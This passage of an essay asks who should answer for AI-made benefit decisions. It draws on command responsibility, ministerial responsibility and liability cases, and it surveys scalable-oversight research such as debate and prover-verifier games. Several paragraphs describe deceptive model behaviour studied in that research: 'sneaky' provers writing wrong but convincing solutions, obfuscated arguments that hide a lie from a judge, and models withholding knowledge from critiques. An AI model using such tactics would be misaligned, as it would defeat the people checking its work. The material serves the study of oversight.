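Military law holds commanders responsible for crimes their soldiers commit. General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's forces in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before the American invasion. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. After the war, an American military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops and sentenced him to death. In 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. It held that a commander must do what is within his power and appropriate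 in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners, but it did not review whether Yamashita had done so.

Justices Murphy and Rutledge, who had both dissented in Dotterweich's case, each wrote a dissent. Murphy noted that the charge did not accuse Yamashita of ordering the atrocities or even of knowing about them. He objected that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his army, and that American officers then condemned him for lacking control. The military commission had reasoned that the crimes were so widespread that a commander who made no effective attempt to discover and stop them could be criminally liable. Murphy's objection is strong if Yamashita really could not reach his troops. It applies equally to an employer who gives an officer 58 seconds for each letter and then disciplines her for missing the mistakes.

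Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from a failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if the commanders knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing such crimes or about to do so. They must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation.

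Civilian superiors have more protection than military commanders. They are responsible only if they knew about their subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and only if the crimes concerned activities under their effective responsibility and control. The usual explanation is that a civilian boss has less control over subordinates than an officer has over soldiers. The civilian rule is the closer comparison for AI, because most people whom an organisation names to answer for an AI system are civilians with fairly ordinary authority.

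The appeal of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how much a commander's liability depends on the measures available to him. Bemba led a Congolese armed movement that sent troops to the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president resist a coup. The troops murdered, raped and pillaged, and in 2016 the trial judges convicted Bemba as their commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. They held that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a commander in one country to investigate crimes in another. They added that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that a court must identify what he should have done rather than imagine, with hindsight, what he might have done.

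The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction, and critics of the acquittal worried that commanders could protect themselves from conviction by staying far away. An agency that buys its AI system from a foreign supplier is also at a distance from the people who could fix it. But the agency chose to buy the system and can stop using it, just as Bemba could have brought his troops home.

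### Ministers and their officials

British ministers answer to Parliament for whole departments, usually without any threat of prosecution. The standard example is Crichel Down, 725 acres of farmland in Dorset that the Air Ministry bought before the Second World War as a bombing range. The land later passed to the Ministry of Agriculture. In 1952 one former owner's family asked to buy back its share, but the ministry decided to keep the land as a single farm. Officials also broke promises to consider other applicants for the land. A public inquiry found no corruption but severely criticised several officials.

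The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, told the House of Commons that he accepted full responsibility for any mistakes his officials made, just as he took credit for their successes (Hansard, 1954). He added that he did not have to endorse whatever they had done or shield them from the proper consequences. He resigned the same day.

Dugdale resigned only partly because of other people's mistakes. He had himself decided to keep the land together, and he told the House that he had known the main facts despite some errors in what officials told him. The government also moved one of the officials to another post. The case therefore gives less support than people often think to the idea that ministers take the blame for what they could not have known.

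Later in the same debate, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, set out a minister's duties in different circumstances. Ministers must defend officials who followed their orders or policy. If an official makes a mistake on a less important matter, the minister should acknowledge it, accept responsibility and correct it. If an official does something reprehensible that the minister disapproves of and did not know about, the minister need not defend it, but he must still tell Parliament what happened because he is the only person who can. This is essentially the distinction between answerability and culpability, since a minister who did not know must still explain what happened but can sometimes avoid blame.

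Practice did not always match even this. In 1956 a navy diver, Commander Crabb, disappeared while secretly inspecting a Soviet warship in Portsmouth harbour. The Prime Minister said that ministers had not authorised the operation, and he refused to explain it. In Hansard's *The Case of Commander Crabb*, an opposition speaker objected that ministers customarily took responsibility for civil servants' decisions as if the decisions were their own. Parliament could hardly question a minister about an operation he disowned and would not describe.

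The courts have a related rule that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. During the Second World War, an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. The company argued that the minister should have considered the matter in person, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 1943. In a passage that *Carltona – A Matter of Intention* quotes at length, Lord Greene explained that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally. The minister must answer to Parliament for the official's decision, and also for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it competently.

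Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943) is probably the closest precedent for the view that people can answer for work they never checked. Officials make decisions for a minister because there are too many for one person to make, but the minister must still answer for them. Lord Greene said that a minister who gave an important matter to an official too junior to handle it competently would have to answer for that to Parliament. The obvious counterpart is a minister who gives benefit decisions to a system that nobody has tested on the self-employed.

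The rule has limits, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). In 1973 the government detained Gerry Adams, later the president of Sinn Féin, without trial. A junior minister appeared to have made the decision, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered it. The Court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape, because the law required the Secretary of State to consider the detention personally. It relied mainly on the wording of the law, but also considered how serious detention is and whether personal decisions would have been too burdensome. A later Secretary of State had managed to consider every such order himself. In an earlier case that the Court contrasted with this one, judges had let junior ministers decide how long life prisoners should serve, when there were 274 such cases in a year. Policy Exchange's *Misjudging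 Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* notes that Parliament passed provisions in 2023 designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively. The exact limits are therefore still contentious.

The rule also depends on the relationship between the minister and the person deciding. *Bourgass in the Supreme Court* (2015), a post on the legal blog Public Law for Everyone, explains that the Court refused to treat prison officers' decisions to keep prisoners in solitary confinement as the minister's own. Officials in a department must follow the minister's instructions, whereas prison governors have some legal duties of their own.

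### When an unread letter counts as a decision

These doctrines assume there is a decision or a violation to answer for. An Australian court had to consider whether a computer-generated letter that nobody had read was a decision.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest. After talking to him, a tax officer entered some information into a computer system that produced letters from templates. The resulting letter, sent in the Deputy Commissioner's name, stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error and he still owed most of the interest. The officer testified that he had not read the letter before it went out, did not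 know how the sentence about interest had got into it, and had not decided whether to cancel the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two votes to one. All three judges thought the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair to Pintarich, but did not expect such cases to arise very often.

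Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought such cases would arise more often as agencies automated their work. He argued that the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the letter looked like a decision to outsiders. If the officer had dictated a letter, received a faulty version from a typist and signed it unread, nobody would let the tax office disown it.

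Kerr's argument is stronger, at least for anyone who thinks that people can answer for work they never checked. Under the majority's test, an agency benefits from not reading its own letters, because the less thought its staff give to an output, the easier it is to deny that they decided anything. The benefits officer considers each letter for 58 seconds, which might be enough of a mental process. If the agency removed her and sent the letters automatically, it could perhaps disown a generous award, and a claimant might have trouble appealing against a refusal that was not legally a decision. Legislators can prevent this by making a computer's decision count as the agency's own. Kerr pointed out that Australia had already done so for the registration of business names.

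### How far an AI system resembles a subordinate

Executives, commanders and ministers mostly answer for people. They can question their subordinates, punish them and use their record to decide how far to trust them. If the doctrines depend on these abilities, they may not apply to someone whose subordinate is an AI system.

A clerk who wrongly refused a claim might explain that she misread a payslip. A language model will also give an explanation if asked, but it may not describe what led to the refusal. A manager can, however, test the system in a way no clerk would tolerate, by running the same application a hundred times and changing only the payslip. The lack of a reliable explanation matters most for ministers, since their main duty is to tell Parliament what happened. Good records of the system's inputs and outputs would help, but a minister who could say only that the model had scored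 the applicant too low would not have explained much.

Punishment is a clearer difference. A clerk has a reason to be careful because she could lose her job. Software has no obvious equivalent, though its owner can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Command responsibility depends heavily on punishment because it concerns other people's crimes, which the commander has a duty to punish or report for prosecution. An AI system can't be a criminal defendant, so Article 28 is useful mainly as an analogy. Food law doesn't have this difficulty, because keeping food where mice could get at it was an offence even if no employee had misbehaved and there was nobody else to punish.

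AI systems often have better records than clerks, because a manager can test a system on thousands of old cases before trusting it with a new one. But a record is a good guide only while the system and the cases stay much the same, and suppliers change their models. An error in a system also affects every office that uses it, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the rules on self-employment gets only her own files wrong. Anyone relying on a system's record therefore has to keep measuring its performance, and to act when the results are bad, as Park and the DeCosters failed to do.

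The criminal doctrines require that a person have power over the conditions in which the work is done. Park could have changed how Acme kept its warehouses clean, and the Court would have let him argue that he couldn't. Murphy objected in *Yamashita* that the general had lost that power, and Bemba's judges disagreed mainly about how much of it he had. An agency that rents its AI system may be unable to alter the model or even learn how it works. But if its head can test the system, limit which claims it handles and stop using it, she has about as much power over it as many executives have over a distant division. Replacing the clerks with software arguably makes it more reasonable to hold her answerable, because fewer people below her could have noticed the problem and refused to go along with it.

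None of this helps an employer who wants the benefits officer to be the named person who answers for the AI's outputs. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals in financial firms answer for particular parts of the business, but it is aimed at people with authority over those parts. The officer has no such authority, and a minister or executive in her position would have a good defence.

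One can also accept that courts have punished people like Dotterweich and still think, as Murphy did, that they were wrong to. A long legal tradition shows that societies find it useful to hold somebody to account, but not that the person deserves blame. The case for culpability is strongest where someone had a warning and the power to act on it. Answerability requires much less, since even a minister who knew nothing can find out what happened, explain it and put it right.

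| Basis for answering | What the person must know | Power the person must hold | What excuses the person | How well it fits an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer | Nothing about the particular violation, though the DeCoster judges relied on what the men should have known | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | Being powerless to prevent or correct it | Well, because no subordinate has to be guilty |
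| Military commander under Article 28 | Knew or should have known of the crimes | Effective control of the forces | Having taken all necessary and reasonable measures within their power | By analogy only, because it concerns crimes by people |
| Civilian superior under Article 28 | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | Effective responsibility for and control of the activity | The same measures, or a lack of clear information | By analogy only, but closer to most named officers |
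| Minister before Parliament | Nothing | Charge of the department | Ignorance may excuse blame, but not a failure to explain | Well, if records show what happened |
| Minister under *Carltona* | Nothing | Authority over the official who decides | The rule does not apply if the law requires a personal decision | Uncertain, because it concerns officials who follow instructions |
| Taking responsibility, in Enoch's sense | Nothing at the time | Enough authority to put things right, if the promise is to mean much | No excuse needed, because the person accepts no fault | Well, if the person takes it on freely |

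## The view that AI can help people check more than they could alone

Researchers in scalable oversight want to expand what people can check, which both critics and defenders of the named officer treat as fixed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgement. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* gives the most ambitious version of the hope, that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, a human has fully understood why it is correct. An officer with that understanding could explain a refusal to a tribunal herself, instead of repeating the system's reasons.

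### When checking is easier than producing

Factorising a number shows why AI might help people check more than they could alone. Someone who looks for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. But if they are given the answer 83 × 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication, even if they don't trust the source. Nobody knows a fast way to factorise numbers hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer, but multiplying the factors is still quick.

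The advantage can disappear when the claim changes slightly. If a system's answer is that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, the checker has nothing to multiply. Benefit decisions can also be easier to check in one direction than the other. If a claimant must meet ten conditions, an officer can confirm a refusal by checking the one condition it cites as unmet, but must check all ten to confirm an award. The mistake that lost the man his housing support is therefore easier to catch than a wrong award would be, provided the letter states the ground for refusing him.

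Many tasks have no easy check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract, where each passage is right only if a competent person would judge it so, and somebody would have to read every passage. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that a person who asks where to go on holiday and is told "Alaska" can't tell whether a better answer exists. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Deciding whether two claimants live together as a couple is probably one of these tasks, because no calculation can settle it and experienced officers could share the same wrong assumptions about couples.

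### How the methods work

The simplest method is to split a task into parts that people can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, where a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. For the sole trader with accounts in three currencies, one person could confirm the payments he received, another the exchange rates, and another his expenses, and the officer would add up the results. In a related method called amplification, AI models learn to do the subtasks, and their combined answers help train a stronger model.

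Splitting a check into parts works badly when the parts are not independent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If a claimant's payslips, tax record and wage return all come from the same faulty payroll, three reviewers can each confirm the wage and all be wrong.

Another method is to have a model write critiques. The system drafts a decision, a model lists possible flaws and where they are, and the officer checks those places instead of searching the whole file. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Their measurements also suggest that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques, so an officer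 can't conclude from an empty list that there are no flaws.

Irving and colleagues propose a form of debate in which two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so exposing the other's mistakes helps a model win.

Suppose the system refuses the sole trader because his income was £18,400 and the limit is £16,000. A second model challenges the refusal and puts his income at £15,400. The drafting model has to break its figure down into £9,000 received through the sterling account, £5,200 through the euro account and £4,200 through the dollar account. The challenger disputes only the euro figure. The drafting model splits that by quarter, and the challenger disputes only the £3,400 for July to September. Most of this is £3,000 received on 14 August,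 which the drafting model counts as a payment from a customer and the challenger counts as a transfer from the trader's own sterling account. The officer opens the sterling statement, finds £3,000 leaving for the euro account on 14 August, and rules against the refusal.

She only had to read one line of a bank statement, which took no knowledge of accounting. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software, in which an argument about a large change to a program comes down to which version of a library the company is running.

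But the transfer proves only that £18,400 is wrong. Whether £15,400 is right depends on neither model having missed anything else, and the officer couldn't explain that figure to a tribunal. The statement also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if the models can lie about the material they reveal, and that debating a coin toss is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. Similarly, a debate about a file can't reveal that a claimant's partner moved out in March if the file doesn't record it.

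Prover-verifier training teaches a model to produce work that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model called the prover writes solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prover is sometimes "helpful" and sometimes "sneaky", writing wrong solutions meant to look right. A prover counts as checkable if its solutions are always correct and convincing, and no sneaky prover of the same family can convince the verifier of a wrong solution. Training a prover for both correctness and checkability can make it somewhat less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a checkable form. The officer would then read the translation, so she would also need some assurance that it matches the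 original solution.

### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can settle questions that are quick to answer. If one model proposes answers, she can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. With a debate of many rounds, she can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, a much larger class that contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

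Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate how debate could help a judge check a claim. Suppose a model states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers and how many are in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and an opponent points to that half. The model splits it again, and after about twenty rounds the two disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that never errs. They call the proof only an analogy and say that whether lies are harder to defend than to refute has to be tested case by case.

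The assumption about computing power turned out to matter a great deal. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people in which the dishonest side could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument. In their example, a huge number is known to have factors, but the dishonest debater claims that it has none below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factorising the number. However often they split the argument, almost every step the judge examines will be true. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or would still be right with a few flaws in it, and they believe that many important decisions aren't supported by either kind.

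*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a firmer guarantee by requiring more of the debaters. One model writes out all its working, the other challenges a step, and people judge only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work, so a thousand-page contract needs no more of them than a ten-page one. The guarantee holds only if a careful person could have checked the working in full, given enough time, and if both models can predict human judgements accurately.

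This guarantee treats human judgement as the standard of truth. In one example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. It estimates that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters vote, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The procedure does not check whether the raters are right. The number of judgements needed is fixed, but it can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a single disputed step would take millions of judgements even in a fairly favourable case. The result therefore describes how the work required grows, and an office could not use it as a procedure.

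Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, she has to read 23 yes-or-no entries, twenty to locate the alleged error and three to check it. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads anything.

The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscated arguments by having the opponent estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to find the error. The model defending the argument must then show that one of the estimates is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the defender gains almost nothing. The drawback is that the method rejects any argument whose conclusion is too sensitive to small changes in its parts, including some correct ones.

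*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that spot checks work only when a few mistakes could not reverse a model's conclusion. Suppose a model says that two-thirds of published papers support some assumption, when in fact most don't. It must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who picks one at random from those it counted as supportive has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If the model instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The paper's protocol lets the opponent win by pointing out that the conclusion is this sensitive to error.

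When each claim rests on further claims, the chance that one attempt exposes a lie shrinks at every level. With three levels it is one in 64, so the opponent needs about 190 attempts for a 95% chance of exposing a lie. That is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom of an argument that splits into 99 parts three times. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside.

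An award that depends on ten conditions is maximally delicate, because one unmet condition overturns it. The officer can check ten conditions, but a claimant whose income is £5 below the limit may have thousands of transactions, and an error in almost any of them could change the result. The theory gives the officer no quicker way to check such a case.

Debate also requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which Chen and colleagues object may be unrealistic. They show that a person could instead spot-check a single model, as long as the result would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes another method meant to work without a truthful model. The checker returns a model to an earlier point in the exchange and asks it something else. Unlike a clerk, the model need not remember the earlier question.

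Most of these results still rely on the judge, whose mistakes may not be random. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that people's biases can lead to systematic errors in this kind of review. To address this, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting an argument win only if it would survive some fraction of wrong judgements. A reader asked how anyone could measure that fraction without correct answers to compare the judgements with. This objection is strong for novel research but weaker for a benefits office, where appeals and careful re-examination can show fairly well which decisions were wrong.

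### A reviewer who makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) comes closest to the officer's situation. In its model, one AI defends one claim to one person, who has limited time and may get a check wrong. The person asks for details and checks them, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

How much each passed check is worth depends on two numbers. The first, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, whatever the AI answers. The other, c, is a lower limit on the probability that she does the check correctly. If a botched check always passes, a false claim gets through with a probability of at most

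q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by q̄. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, the person accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the 5% limit holds even if the AI adapts its answers to the person's questions.

If a check catches a false claim half the time, a perfect reviewer needs five checks to meet the target for false claims. A reviewer who does nine checks in ten correctly has a q̄ of 0.55 and needs six. But her mistakes can also cause a true claim to be rejected, since it only has to fail one check. Even if the AI always answers properly, the theory guarantees a true claim only a 53% chance of passing all six (0.9^6). Longer reviews let through fewer false claims but reject more true ones, so sometimes no length of review meets the targets for both.

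Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference timetable with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If one requirement is broken, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. A reviewer who is right nine times in ten would need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of missing the problem down to the 5% target. She would need 1,663 if she chose only a fifth of her questions at random and used the rest to follow up what the AI said. In the example, she has time for 20 checks. Even with time for 332, the guaranteed chance that she would accept a correct timetable would be below one in a quadrillion. If she made no mistakes, checking each of the 100 requirements once would show whether the timetable was correct.

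Small checks work better when each can expose an error anywhere in the work. Zhang and colleagues consider an AI that multiplies two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. A person can check the answer without redoing the whole multiplication, using a randomised test that catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Five such tests accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. The researchers assume that a person who redoes the full multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk, above the 5% target. But they chose these reliability figures for illustration, and the full multiplication also meets the target if they halve its assumed difficulty. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can do such checks reliably.

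An employer could not measure c by averaging a reviewer's past results, because the limit has to hold for every check, including one where the AI's answer is accurate but confusingly laid out. Bowkis and colleagues also caution that when developers train a system to satisfy reviewers, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. An officer who spots 90% of ordinary errors may spot far fewer of those.

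### Grounds for trusting the tools

Most of this research is about training AI systems, so a human may judge debates during training but none afterwards. In the 2023 protocol, people who use the finished system accept its answer unless the opposing model objects. A benefits office could have its officer check the letters that drew objections. If the opposing model objected to 20 of the day's 500 letters, she would have 24 minutes for each, and a proper check takes ten. She would also be approving the other 480 because the model had not objected to them.

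Naito's complaint that an AI checker is a second system she can't verify applies to those 480 letters, but much less to the other 20. Once the officer has seen the £3,000 transfer on a bank statement, the reliability of the model that pointed to it doesn't matter. But she still has to trust the opposing model when it flags nothing, and trust that the records are genuine and the list of things to check is complete.

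A mathematical guarantee would not be enough by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the written argument a developer might give for relying on a system trained this way. It calls for a proof that the debate method works, and names obfuscated arguments as the main way the method could fail. Such proofs can be wrong, as in an early version of the prover-estimator paper, where three of its authors later found and corrected an error in the main theorem. A benefits officer could hardly have found that error herself, and even a correct theorem wouldn't show whether her office's claims and records meet its assumptions.

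She could reasonably rely on more ordinary evidence. Somebody could plant errors in real files, including those of self-employed claimants, and tell her how many the opposing model missed. The agency could use an opposing model from a different developer, which might be less likely to share the drafting model's mistakes, and get statements directly from the banks. Good results from such tests would give her a reasonable excuse if a wrong letter got through. But she can't plant errors in her own queue without knowing where they are, and a supplier is unlikely to give a clerk its test results.

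## The view that organisations should answer instead of individuals

Supporters of the fourth view think the agency should answer because it has power that the officer lacks. A supplier may refuse to show her its test results, but it can hardly refuse an agency that makes them a condition of the contract. The agency also chose the system, set the quota of 500 letters, and saves the wages of the ten extra officers it would need to check them all. It can afford to pay the man who lost his housing support, and if he can claim against it, he doesn't have to wait for anyone to work out whether the officer, her manager or an engineer is to blame.

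### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. At the benefits office, an engineer may have trained the system on too few self-employed claimants. A purchasing team took the supplier's word that it worked, a manager set the quota, and the officer approved the letter. Each did something fairly ordinary, and the mistake would not have happened without all of them.

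The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. Teams write software and build it partly from other companies' code, so an error may have no single author. She also complained that people treat bugs as inevitable, and that software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability. One of her remedies was to make producers of defective consumer software pay for the harm it causes, even without proof that they were at fault.

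Thompson himself opposed making organisations answer instead of individuals. He thought blaming a whole organisation hides the differences between the people in it, and he preferred to ask what each official did and knew. That is a good way to find out who deserves blame, but it is too slow to help the man pay his rent.

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Petrin (2026) expects that there will rarely be nobody to hold to account, because harm from AI usually results from a company's failures in design, testing, deployment or supervision. The difficulty is often legal. In Britain and Canada, a company generally commits a civil wrong only if someone acting for it does, so a claim can fail if nobody can prove that a person committed one. Some American courts have instead added together what several employees did or knew.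 Petrin proposes that companies owe their own duty to use AI safely. A court could then find that the benefits office as a whole was careless, even if nobody in it was careless enough to be liable alone.

### Paying without finding anyone to blame

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the delivery company. But the employee must have done something wrong. If the officer took as much care as anyone could in 58 seconds, she may have committed no wrong for the agency to pay for. A court also cannot treat the AI system as the careless employee, because, as Petrin explains, the law generally reserves that role for humans and legal entities. Vicarious liability may therefore not help the man if the officer was careful,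 though he could still argue that her manager was careless to set such a quota.

Product liability applies to whoever made or sold the system. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In practice this can be little different from proving carelessness, because courts often consider which risks the maker could have foreseen when they decide whether a design was defective. A system that is right 99 times in 100 may not count as defective. Product liability also mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so it would be little use to someone who had lost only money.

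Insurance can compensate people even when nobody did wrong and no product was defective. The agency doesn't know which of the day's letters are wrong, but it can predict that about five will be. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant £400 on average, the expected loss is £2,000 a day, or £4 a letter. The agency could put £4 per letter into a fund and pay claimants without investigating each mistake. An insurer could do the same and charge more to offices with worse records, which would give them a reason to test their systems. Ordinary liability insurance, by contrast, pays only when the policyholder is legally liable.

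Petrin doubts that strict liability, where the organisation pays whether or not it was at fault, suits AI in general, because the risks vary so much between uses. It may suit particular uses. Benefit decisions seem a reasonable candidate, since an agency can measure its error rate and the losses are fairly easy to calculate.

### An airline's chatbot and a carmaker's Autopilot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, published on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel.

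In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

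The tribunal found Air Canada negligent without having to identify a negligent employee. The airline did not even explain what kind of system its chatbot was. It was liable but hardly answerable, since Moffatt got the money without learning how the mistake had happened.

In October 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data when they use AI systems, even autonomous ones, as Hodge reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (2026). The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* had already stated that an AI agent is not a legal entity, even if the organisation using it tries to blame it for errors. These statements rule out blaming the software, but they do not specify who inside the company has to explain what happened.

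Companies sometimes win when they are sued over AI outputs. Petrin describes a 2025 case in which a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after a man sued over allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. Courts have given weight to warnings and to the care a developer takes to reduce errors. A benefits agency should find it harder to rely on a warning, since its claimants can't take their claims elsewhere.

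The jury in Benavides v. Tesla (2025) had to divide the fault between Tesla and the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

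In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, rejecting Tesla's argument that it should not be blamed for what a distracted driver did (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

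Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. The case is now before a federal appeals court. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked that court to throw out the verdict and reject the punitive damages as excessive, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

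After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. In the Florida civil case, the jury could hold both the driver and the company responsible because it could divide fault by percentage. It still assigned the driver twice as much fault as the company, which seems fair because the driver could have looked up. An officer who had no way of finding the mistake should bear a much smaller share.

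### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the closest real case to the benefits office. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to find people it suspected had been overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

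Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting that she had no income. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The department demanded money back unless she could show otherwise.

Robodebt's averaging method was simple arithmetic, and the Department of Human Services checked its results. In 2014 the department found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the method might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials calculated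 overpayments would not change.

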